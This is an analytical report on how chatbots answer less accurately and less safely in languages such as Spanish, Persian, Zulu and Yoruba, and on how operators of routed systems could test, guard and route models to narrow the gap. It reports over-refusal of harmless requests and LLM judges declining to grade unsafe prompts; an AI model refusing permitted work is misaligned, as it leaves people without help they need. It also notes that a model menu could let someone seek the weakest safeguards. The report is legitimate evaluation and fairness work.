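Most people affected by a language gap are asking ordinary questions, not trying to get past a filter. Someone who asks in Spanish how to vote by mail, or in Zulu about a medicine, may get a worse answer than they would in English. Three 2026 studies tested questions like these, but each compared the same models in different languages, so none isolates the effect of a router.

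### Voting, war and medicine

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models on elections in ten US states. They did this work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. They asked each model 20 questions about each state in both English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the questions were about things a voter might want to know, such as which identification to bring. The other five contained false or misleading claims.

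On the voters' questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. Outdated or wrong answers were also more common in Spanish (18%, compared with 12% in English), but most of the difference came from omissions. A Spanish speaker might get the right basic answer without the deadline, or without being told that voters who lack identification can cast a provisional ballot. When the question was whether people could vote by mail, 77% of the English answers were complete, compared with 42% of the Spanish ones.

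The models rejected false claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, so a test that used only misleading questions would have missed nearly all of the gap.

GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time in English and 82% in Spanish, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. GPT-5.5 did better in Spanish than four of the other five models did in English. If a router chose among these models, its choice could affect a Spanish speaker more than a good model's drop from English to Spanish.

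The researchers ran each question only once. They also picked states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the error rates are probably higher than a typical voter would see. They reached five of the six models through programming interfaces, which may lack the instructions and filters in consumer apps. The ChatGPT result may be out of date, because the test took place in June and an October 20 update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes adding voting information compiled with election officials to ChatGPT "across languages".

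The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared English and Persian answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in March 2026, soon after the US-Israeli war on Iran began. Its report, *Lost in Translation*, gives a total of 800 answers to eight questions, each asked ten times per model and language. Eight questions would give only 640 answers, but ten would give 800, and one table includes a "Prompt 10".

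One question was whether recent US behaviour had been "Jewlike". Gemini's English answers identified the word as antisemitic, while its Persian answers mostly discussed national interests and strategy. Some Persian answers from Claude and Gemini treated the war as a hypothetical future event. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, and its Persian answers none.

ADL separates gaps in interpretation from gaps in knowledge. People may disagree about how much a model should comment on the Persian equivalent of "Jewlike", a common insult, but an answer that overlooks a war is worse in any culture.

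The study is better evidence that a difference exists than of how large it is, because it gives no rates. Gemini translated the Persian answers into English, and a native speaker checked only a random sample of 20 and some of the quoted answers. The questions assumed a user who had encountered conspiracy theories, so they don't represent ordinary use very well. The title of ADL's press release, *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), is stronger than the examples support. One of Grok's Persian answers warned that "puppet for the Jews" could be offensive and that it recalled old stereotypes, and one of Claude's described the war correctly.

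Web search may explain part of the gap in both studies. In the election test, only a third of the answers without sources were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten of such answers were. De la Fuente and colleagues think the models had probably not searched the web for these answers. A model that searches less often in Spanish or Persian will miss recent events and rule changes even if it handles the language well.

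*HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, provides contrary evidence, at least on refusals. Medical experts checked and corrected its translations. GPT-4o refused most often, with eight refusals in 400 answers in Zulu (2.00%), six in 400 in Swahili (1.50%) and none in English. Two newer models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, together refused three times in 7,200 answers, and Gemini 3 Flash never refused.

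These models therefore seldom turned patients away because of their language, but that does not show that the answers were good. Across a wider set of ten models, an LLM judge gave 22.5% of the Zulu answers a low safety score. On questions with fixed answers, 14 models scored an average of 28.9 percentage points lower in Zulu than in English.

The best models had much smaller gaps. For the five proprietary models, accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu averaged 1.9 to 5.5 points below accuracy in the six higher-resource languages. Accuracy across the middle half of all 14 models spanned 8.5 points in English and 44.4 points in Zulu, so a router's choice of model could matter far more to a Zulu speaker than to an English speaker.

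### Safety equity and knowledge equity

*Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats safety and quality as separate problems. Safety equity means that a model protects speakers of every language equally well, and knowledge equity means that it answers their harmless questions equally well. The election study found a large gap in knowledge and almost none in handling false claims, so a model can do well on one kind of equity and badly on the other.

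In their test, models get the same question in several languages and should give answers with the same meaning. Among 74 languages, the average rate of harmful answers was 1.04% in the four safest and 27.7% in the four least safe. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are now very old.

Comparing answers across languages is useful for finding problems, but whether the answers match doesn't determine whether they're fair. A Swahili speaker in Nairobi who needs an emergency vet should get a different phone number from an English speaker in Ohio. Matching answers can also both be wrong, as when a model gives both speakers the same incorrect dose of a drug.

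Weak safety in one language can also harm people who don't speak it. If the dog poisoner gets help in Yoruba, the neighbour whose dog is poisoned may not speak Yoruba, and with a translation program the poisoner needn't speak it either. The rate of harmful answers in Yoruba therefore doesn't directly measure how much harm Yoruba speakers suffer. Bad advice usually harms the person who asked for it, such as the voter who misses a deadline.

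### An argument that the difference is unfair

A difference between groups isn't automatically unfair. The case for calling it unfair rests on four premises:

1. Some language groups face a higher risk than others.
2. They did not choose the higher risk.
3. They cannot see it.
4. The operator could reduce it at reasonable cost.

If all four premises are true, the operator is leaving people with a risk that they never accepted, can't easily avoid and could be spared fairly cheaply. That seems unfair even if nobody intended it. But each one is open to dispute.

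**Is the risk higher?** A different model isn't necessarily worse, and a local one may serve its speakers better. AfriqueQwen, for example, scored higher than Gemma in African languages. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider smaller models for related languages instead of fitting every language into one model.

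This is a good objection to requiring the same model for everyone. But it assumes that the local model lowers risk, which only a test in the relevant language can show. The test should also include the best alternative the operator has. Beating Gemma doesn't show that AfriqueQwen is the right choice, because GPT-5.6 Luna scored far higher than both.

**Did the users choose the difference?** A community may want its chatbot to follow its own laws and norms. Some Persian speakers might reasonably object to an American organisation deciding how a model should treat a Persian word. ADL acknowledges that it used a Western framework, and it had native speakers review the questions and findings partly for this reason.

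Differences in law can't explain the results on election questions, though. A Spanish speaker and an English speaker in Ohio vote under the same rules and need to be given the same deadline. Even where the law does differ, a government's decision to restrict a model doesn't mean the model's users have consented. OpenAI's localisation policy allows changes in tone but not in the substance of the facts, which is roughly the right limit.

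Fluent bilinguals who know that the English answers are better could avoid the risk by writing in English, so for them continuing in Spanish is partly a choice. People who speak little English, or who don't know about the gap, don't have that choice.

Some products show which model answered. This only slightly weakens the claim that the difference is hidden, because the voter can't tell from a model's name how often it leaves out a deadline in Spanish. An answer with a missing deadline also looks complete. To notice the omission, the voter would have to ask again in English or already know the rule.

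A plain warning that answers are less reliable in Zulu would resolve this part of the complaint. It would help people who could use another language or ask a doctor. Someone who speaks only Zulu and has no doctor nearby would know about the risk but couldn't avoid it.

**Could the operator reduce the difference at reasonable cost?** There are about 7,000 languages, and no company can soon make a model equally safe in all of them. If operators had to wait for equal safety, speakers of many languages would have no service, and a slightly less reliable answer in Zulu may be much better than none.

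That is a strong objection to a rule of "equal or nothing", but the premise requires only affordable improvements. In the invented product, sending all Yoruba requests to the safer model, A, would reroute only 4.5% of the product's requests and cut the Yoruba harmful-answer rate from 28% to 10%. An operator that declined couldn't reasonably say that its only alternative was to withdraw Yoruba.

The remaining 10% is harder to blame on the operator if no better model exists. Whether to offer the service would then depend on the subject and on what people would use instead. A mediocre news summary does little damage, but a wrong medicine dose stated confidently can be worse than no answer.

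### Equal rates, a minimum, or priority to the worst off?

People who accept this argument can still disagree about what the operator should aim for. It could aim for equal rates of harmful answers across groups. It could set a minimum level of safety for everyone. Or it could give priority to the worst off, so the same improvement counts for more when it goes to a less protected group.

The invented product shows how these standards can conflict. Sending every request to A would be safest, but suppose the operator can't afford it. Suppose also that the minimum standard caps each group's harmful-answer rate at 10%.

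| Policy | English | Hindi | Yoruba | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current routing | 2.6% | 8% | 28% | 4.7% |
| Weaken the English and Hindi safeguards | 28% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Send all English and Hindi requests to A | 2% | 4% | 28% | 3.6% |
| Send all Yoruba requests to A | 2.6% | 8% | 10% | 3.8% |

Making English and Hindi less safe is the only policy here that produces equal rates, but it fails the minimum for all three groups. It doesn't help Yoruba speakers, the worst-off group, whose rate stays at 28%, and it reduces protection for English and Hindi speakers. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection: if equality is all that matters, a change that helps nobody can count as an improvement.

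An operator is unlikely to do this on purpose, but a measure of equality can still favour the wrong model, as it would have with Qwen in the South Asian study. Among the models Dong and colleagues tested, Gemma-7b's harmful-answer rate had the lowest relative variation between languages, but it was above 10% in 65 of the 74 languages. Gemini-pro's rate had the highest relative variation but was never above 10%.

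Sending the Yoruba requests to A is the only policy in the table that meets the minimum, and it is also best for the worst off. Sending the English and Hindi requests to A instead would give a slightly lower average but leave the Yoruba rate at 28%.

Once every group is at or below 10%, the minimum is met, and the operator could spend the rest of its safety budget on English. Under the priority standard, it would still favour Yoruba, the worst-off group, unless the same money could do much more good elsewhere. But a minimum is easier to write into a contract or a law, because an outsider can check a single number.

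The choice of limit matters a great deal. If it were 5%, no policy in the table would meet it, since even under policy A, 10% of harmful Yoruba requests get harmful answers. The operator would have to improve the model or withdraw the service, and withdrawing it would bring back the problem of leaving people without one.

Both standards also depend on how the operator defines "badly off". Sending all Yoruba requests to A would raise over-refusal for Yoruba speakers from 6.5% to 20%, so more owners of poisoned dogs would be refused help. The operator could reasonably set separate limits for harmful answers and needless refusals, then give priority to the worst-off groups within those limits. But someone would still have to decide how many needless refusals are worth accepting to prevent one harmful answer.

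### What companies have promised

Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). One of the two commitments is to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultural contexts.

The commitments are voluntary, and the one on languages concerns testing rather than reaching a given level of safety. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) quotes wording that leaves "flexibility" in the choice of tools and evaluation methods. A company could therefore keep its promise by testing many languages, even if it found a large gap and did not close it.

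The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's summary, expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme that began with the G7. It gives the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, as the deadline for publishing data on how people use AI, but mentions no deadline for the language tests. It names only eleven of the thirteen signatories, and those eleven don't include xAI or DeepSeek, two of the six developers in the election study.

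Reactions were mixed. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the existence of any commitments "a good sign" and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, said the official outcome left out many of the dangers discussed at the summit. Singh and colleagues found that the governments' separate declaration never used the word "safety", which had appeared 15 times in the declaration from the first summit in 2023.

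Bhatia and colleagues welcome the language commitment but worry that companies could treat it as a formality. For example, a company that only translates its English health test into an Indian language may leave out questions about tuberculosis, which is much more common in India than in most Western countries.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't give people a general right to equal safety in every language. Its more demanding rules cover high-risk uses, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. Providers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could endanger people or lead to illegal discrimination. Where appropriate, their instructions must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups. A triage system that worked badly for Romanian speakers could therefore fail to meet the Act's requirements, even though the Act sets no maximum error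 rate for each language.

A general chatbot that answers a question about voting or a sick dog would usually fall outside these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, so they may also take longer to apply. The Act requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but doesn't require them to disclose which model is answering. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. A serious safety failure in one language might count as such a risk, but the Act doesn't specify a test for each language.

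Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, explicitly requires the largest online platforms and search engines to consider regional and linguistic aspects when they assess the risks their services create, including risks to fundamental rights and elections. This duty applies to a chatbot only if it counts as a platform or search engine and has enough users in the EU.

Anti-discrimination law may cover some cases indirectly. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language, but it mainly binds EU institutions and national governments applying EU law. The Race Equality Directive covers private companies that offer services to the public, but it protects racial and ethnic origin, not language as such. A company can still violate the directive with a neutral-looking rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim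 and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

In a 2015 case from Bulgaria, an electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres up, where people could hardly read them, in a mostly Roma district, and at normal height elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice held that this could be discrimination, even though the company did it to everyone in the district, including a shopkeeper who wasn't Roma. By analogy, a router that sent messages in Romani to a clearly worse model might disadvantage Roma users even if it never recorded anyone's ethnicity.

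The analogy has limits. In a 2017 case about a car loan, the same court held that a person's country of birth was not enough on its own to establish ethnic origin, which depends on several factors. Language can be one of those factors, but this argument would probably be harder to make for Spanish, which people of many ethnic origins speak, than for Romani. The operator could also defend its router by showing that the other model was the best one available for the language.

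US law has similar gaps. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination based on national origin in programmes that receive federal money, and courts have sometimes treated language as closely related to national origin. But in a 2001 case about Alabama's English-only driving tests, the Supreme Court held that individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, not for a policy's unequal effects. Intent would be difficult to show if an operator had chosen its router to save money.

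The Voting Rights Act sets a more specific rule for elections. Places with enough citizens who speak certain minority languages and have limited English must provide election materials in those languages. Texas, for instance, must provide them in Spanish. This duty falls on election authorities, so it doesn't require a private chatbot to explain election rules equally well in English and Spanish.

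## What can the operator of a routed system do?

An operator can test each model before sending it any traffic. The operator can also act when the router picks a model, before the model reads the message, when a guard model checks the exchange, and when the user sees the answer. Most of these remedies address only one or two of the three sources of unequal safety: a model's weakness in some languages, differences between models, and a router that sends some groups to worse models more often.

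### Better routing and more escalation

Training the router on several languages makes its predictions more reliable. In the mathematics test by Paganelli and colleagues, this reduced the average gap between predicted and actual success by 38% to 69%, depending on the model, without any extra training problems. The operator has to collect graded answers from every model in every language, and to collect more when it replaces a model.

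Better routing can't help much if every available model is weak in Yoruba. In *PolyRoute*, sending non-English customer messages to the multilingual model instead of the English one raised accuracy by about 16 points. A multilingual model with extra training on the task scored another 19 points higher.

The operator can also send a request to a stronger model when the system is unsure, for example about the language. If a detector can't tell whether a short message is Swahili, the router can choose the model that does best across all languages. This should cost little if such messages are rare, but it won't help when the detector labels Shona as English with high confidence.

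The other kind of doubt is about the answer. A small model answers first, and if its confidence is low, the system passes the request to a larger model. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three pairs of small open models on multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. Sending the least confident half of the questions to the larger model beat sending a random half by 1.4 to 4.7 points on reading comprehension and by 2.5 to 5.6 points on sorting texts by topic.

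The small models' confidence was almost useless on questions that needed knowledge and reasoning. Even in the most confident fifth of their answers, they were wrong 63% to 86% of the time. A question about a dangerous dose of rat poison is probably more like these questions than like sorting texts by topic.

Escalation can also be uneven. The share of questions that went to the larger model differed between languages by up to 30 points. Giving every language the same quota hardly changed overall accuracy, but it moved some escalations from other languages to English, which had received the fewest on average, presumably because the small models were more confident in it. Accuracy in the worst-served language fell in five of the nine comparisons and rose in one, though never by more than two points. An operator who cares most about the worst-off group should probably not aim for equal quotas.

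Escalating a quarter of the questions to the larger model took 28% to 58% less time than using that model for every question. Escalating half took 1% to 32% less time.

A more cautious router can call several models for one request. *RACER* (2026) describes a router that limits the probability that its selection leaves out all the best models, and that can decline to choose if none is suitable. It needed up to 58.6% fewer calls than a system that always calls every model, but it still costs more than calling one.

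All of these methods look for correct answers, so the operator also needs a signal for harm.

### Translating into English

If models work best in English, the operator can translate a Yoruba message into English, get an answer, and translate the answer back. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *No One Fits All*, compared answering in the original language with answering through English, using an exam-style test in ten languages. They also trained a classifier to pick the better of the two answers for each question. These are the results for DeepSeek-v3.1:

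| | Original language | Through English | Classifier's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4% | 86.0% | 86.8% |
| Hindi | 83.1% | 84.4% | 84.7% |
| Swahili | 71.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 61.6% | 63.7% |
| Korean | 36.1% | 84.8% | 84.9% |
| Average of all ten | 72.5% | 81.7% | 82.3% |

Translation made little difference in Chinese and a large one in Yoruba. The difference appears even larger in Korean, but the prompt may be the cause. In another comparison in the paper, a different Korean prompt raised accuracy from 36.7% to 77.6% without translating the question, while the same change raised accuracy in Yoruba by only about one percentage point.

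The classifier improves on always translating by only 0.6 points, and it requires generating both answers before choosing one. A fixed rule that translates only low-resource languages would make more sense for most operators.

These gains may be larger than real users would see. The questions were originally in English, so translating them back mostly recovers the original. A Yoruba speaker's own message may refer to a local food, law or insult that has no good English equivalent. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which translation did worse on questions about culture.

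The test measured accuracy, but the African-language results from Azime and colleagues suggest that translation could also improve safety. The African-adapted AfriqueQwen3.5 9B was safer than Gemma 4 E4B in the African languages, but Gemma was safer on the English versions of the same prompts. Gemma would therefore be the better choice if translation were perfect, so an operator who adds translation should reconsider which model to use. GPT-5.6 Luna would gain only about two points, which hardly justifies an extra step that can introduce errors.

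An operator can also translate text into English before checking it for safety. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that when the best direct classifier had not been trained on similar data, translating first detected abuse better in 13 of 16 languages. When the classifier had been trained on such data, translating first was better in only three of seven. The benefit was greater for languages with more text, the reverse of the pattern Wu and colleagues found. This may be because a rough translation can preserve enough of an exam question to answer it but lose the one word that makes a message abusive.

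Some translation models refuse to translate abusive text because of their safety training, so the classifier has nothing to check. Extra training in translation reduced these refusals but sometimes made detection less accurate in low-resource languages. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) found that translating memes removed context that models need to recognise hate, and it advises against relying on translation for moderation.

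Translation adds two steps to each exchange, along with their cost and delay. If another company provides the translation, that company also receives the user's messages. Translation also doesn't remove differences in how safely the models respond in English.

### The same guard on every route

A shared guard model checks requests or answers the same way whichever model the router picks. This removes one difference between routes, but it doesn't make them equally safe. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful answers in English and 30% in Yoruba. If two models give harmful answers to 10% and 30% of harmful Yoruba requests, the guard lowers those rates to 7% and 21%. The second model's rate is still three times the first's, and the guard protects Yoruba speakers much less than English speakers.

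Gaps like this are realistic. Azime and colleagues asked guard models to label requests in ten African languages as safe or unsafe. Nearly half of the guards had F1 scores of 53.1% or lower. Random guessing would score around 50%, since about half of the requests were harmful. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful requests, while the other guards mostly flagged harmless ones.

An overall accuracy figure can hide these errors. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that several guards flag too few requests in languages other than English. On one multilingual test, Llama Guard 3 was right 95% of the time when it flagged a request, but it caught only 29% of harmful requests.

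A larger guard may not help the speakers who need it most. Sabadin and colleagues tested how well guards distinguish hateful messages from harmless look-alikes. Across nine languages, the average AUC was 0.65 for a small guard and 0.81 for a larger one from the same family. But the larger guard raised the AUC only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, and both guards scored 0.54 in romanised Hindi. The guards were designed to check requests to chatbots, so this was not quite their intended task.

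Training on the right languages looks more promising. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard for English and ten Indian languages whose average F1 score was only about 0.01 lower in the Indian languages than in English. Azime and colleagues trained a small model, Tiny Aya Earth, on requests paired with suitable answers or refusals. Its F1 score for recognising unsafe requests in the African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. The same method worked less well on another model. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B scored 90.6% without this training, so an operator might do better to start with a different model.

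*CREST* (2025) proposes a way to cover 100 languages by training on only 13. It sorts the languages into groups and trains on one or two high-resource languages from each. That could work well for a language that closely resembles one of the 13, but the operator would still have to check whether it works for Yoruba.

Some guards also take a written policy on what to block as input. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guards on conversations in ten African languages, with the policy either in English or in the language of the conversation.

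| F1 score | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |

Translating the policy made five of the eight guards worse, including the largest. An operator should probably keep the policy in English unless the guard performs better with the translation in a test, as DynaGuard would. Poor translation may partly explain the decline. Machine-translated Yoruba policies averaged 54% on an automatic quality score, compared with 92% for the conversations, although the researchers dropped the worst translations before testing the guards.

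Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* looks at the same problem in English and Farsi. Three chatbots answered 30 questions about asylum in each language, and three guards graded every answer against English and Farsi versions of the same policy. One guard, Glider, changed its score by at least two points for 36% to 53% of the answers when only the policy's language changed. GPT-5-nano, which gave a pass or fail, changed its verdict for 10% to 21%.

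The third guard, FlowJudge, changed its score by that much for at most 3% of the answers, but a stable guard isn't much use if it approves nearly everything. A bilingual researcher gave Mistral Small's Farsi answers an average of 3.55 out of 5, noticeably lower than its English answers, while FlowJudge gave them more than 4.6 under either policy. An operator who chose a guard only for its consistency would pick the one that missed this drop in quality. The test was small, with one human grader, and FlowJudge and Glider each ran only once.

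A general policy can miss the danger in advice that sounds harmless. For example, telling an asylum seeker to contact their home country's embassy could expose them to arrest if they are a political refugee. Recognising this risk takes knowledge of the user's situation as well as their language.

Running a guard on every exchange adds cost and delay. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) describes SafeRoute, which limits both by using a small guard for most inputs and a large one only for hard cases. But SafeRoute is itself a router, so it could be wrong about which Yoruba messages are hard. The smaller version of *HaloGuard 1.0* also takes little compute because it has only 0.8 billion parameters. HaloGuard checks only requests, however, so an operator who uses it needs another guard to catch harmful answers to innocent-looking questions.

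Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that builds safety systems, recommend sending uncertain cases in under-served languages to human reviewers who speak them. This might work for a moderation queue, but a user asking how to help a poisoned dog can't wait for a reviewer.

### Testing each model before it gets the traffic

The operator can require a model to pass a release test before it is sent messages in a given language, with a rule such as "no model receives Yoruba messages until it has passed in Yoruba." The test needs both harmful requests and harmless ones on similar subjects, and it should run the model with the same instructions and guard it will have in the product.

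Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the usual error rate is 10%, testing about 200 cases per language gives an 80% chance of detecting a language whose rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 cases. Testing two models with 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each of twelve languages would produce 9,600 answers. Native speakers would need 160 hours to grade them at one minute per answer.

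The pass mark also needs care. Suppose the limit is a harmful-answer rate of 10%, and the operator passes any model with at most 20 harmful answers in 200. A model with a true rate of 12% would still pass about one time in five. The operator could instead require the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval to be below 10%, which allows at most 11 harmful answers. That protects users better, but it will sometimes reject a model that is within the limit.

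Using an LLM judge is cheaper, but the judge may refuse to grade the most important cases. When Azime and colleagues tested judges on unsafe prompts, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to give a verdict for 5% of those in English and 36% of those in the African languages. Claude Fable 5 failed for 63% in English and 71% in the African languages, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 0.1% in both. An operator who used Gemini as the judge and dropped the ungraded cases would lose more than a third of the unsafe prompts in the African-language test. People who know the language should grade the cases the judge doesn't, along with a sample of the rest.

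A model can also pass a safety test on familiar requests and fail on new ones. Bhatti and Vaddina chose a model using one set of English requests, then compared it with the best model for a second set. The chosen model's rate of harmful answers on the second set was 0.3 to 3 percentage points higher when they split the requests at random, and 4.5 to 11.3 points higher when the second set contained whole categories that the first did not. An operator can check for this problem by holding back a few categories, such as fraud or self-harm, until the final test.

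The operator has to repeat the test in every affected language when it updates either model, changes the guard or rewrites the instructions. Changing only the router doesn't affect how either model answers a given request, but it can change which requests each model receives. The operator should therefore check again what share of requests each model receives and test a sample through the whole product.

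Release tests address both a model's weakness in a language and the differences between models, but they don't prevent routing errors. If the router misidentifies a Shona message as English, it may send the message to a model that has passed the tests only in English. Fallback models create the same risk, so they should pass the tests in every language they might receive.

### Telling users which model answered

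Some products already name the model, as Anthropic does after a fallback and Apple does with its "Ask Qwen" button. There seems to be little evidence on whether such labels lead people to safer answers. A short warning would be more useful than a name, for example that the model has not passed the operator's Yoruba safety test, and this warning should be in Yoruba.

The operator should also name the model that produced each answer. MultiTurnRoute reports that existing routers treat every message separately, so a conversation can move to another model halfway through.

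Letting users switch models would help a dog owner whose harmless question was refused, but a poisoner could use the same menu to find the model with the weakest safeguards. The operator can reduce that risk by offering only models that have passed testing in the user's language. The menu would still mainly help people who notice it and know which model to pick, so the default model has to be safe enough for everyone else.

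### What a minimum standard would change for Yoruba speakers

In the invented product, most Yoruba requests go to the cheaper model, B, which gives harmful answers to 30% of harmful Yoruba requests. Even the safer model, A, does so for 10%. To meet a 10% limit, the operator would have to send every Yoruba request to A, because any use of B would push the rate above the limit.

How the operator words the standard determines where Hindi requests go. B gives harmful answers to 12% of harmful Hindi requests, but the overall rate for Hindi speakers is 8% because half of their requests go to A. A limit on each group's rate would not change Hindi routing, while a limit on each model's rate would move all Hindi requests to A as well. Suppose that B costs a quarter as much as A per request and that ordinary requests are split between the models in the same proportions as harmful ones.

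| | Current routing | 10% limit for each group | 10% limit for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba requests | 90% to B | All to A | All to A |
| Hindi requests | Half to B | Half to B | All to A |
| Harmful answers, Yoruba | 28% | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful answers, Hindi | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Harmful answers, average | 4.7% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Over-refusal, Yoruba | 6.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Cost, if always using A is 100 | 79 | 82 | 88 |

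The group limit would raise the model bill by about 4%, and the model limit by about 11%. Testing would cost extra. An operator who couldn't afford the 4% could pay for the Yoruba change by raising the share of English requests that go to B from 20% to about 26%. The harmful-answer rate for English speakers would rise from 2.6% to 2.8%, while the Yoruba rate would still fall to 10%. If Yoruba requests cost more than English ones because they break into more tokens, the operator would have to move a few more English requests to B.

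The more serious drawback is over-refusal, because A refuses 20% of harmless Yoruba requests on sensitive subjects. If the operator also limited over-refusal to 10%, neither model nor any mixture of the two would pass in Yoruba, and the operator would need another remedy.

A guard could make B acceptable if it caught two-thirds of B's harmful Yoruba answers and blocked no more than about 5% of the harmless ones. Many current guards might struggle to do that in Yoruba.

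The operator could also translate Yoruba requests into English. Suppose translation preserved the meaning of four in five requests, those requests got each model's English results, and the rest did no better than before. A would give harmful answers to 3.6% of harmful requests and refuse 7.2% of harmless ones. B's rates would be 10% and 2.6%. Both would meet both limits, though B only just, so the cheaper model might be able to serve Yoruba speakers after all. But the four-in-five figure is a guess, and a bad translation could make the owner's question sound like the poisoner's. The operator would have to test the translated route in Yoruba before using it.
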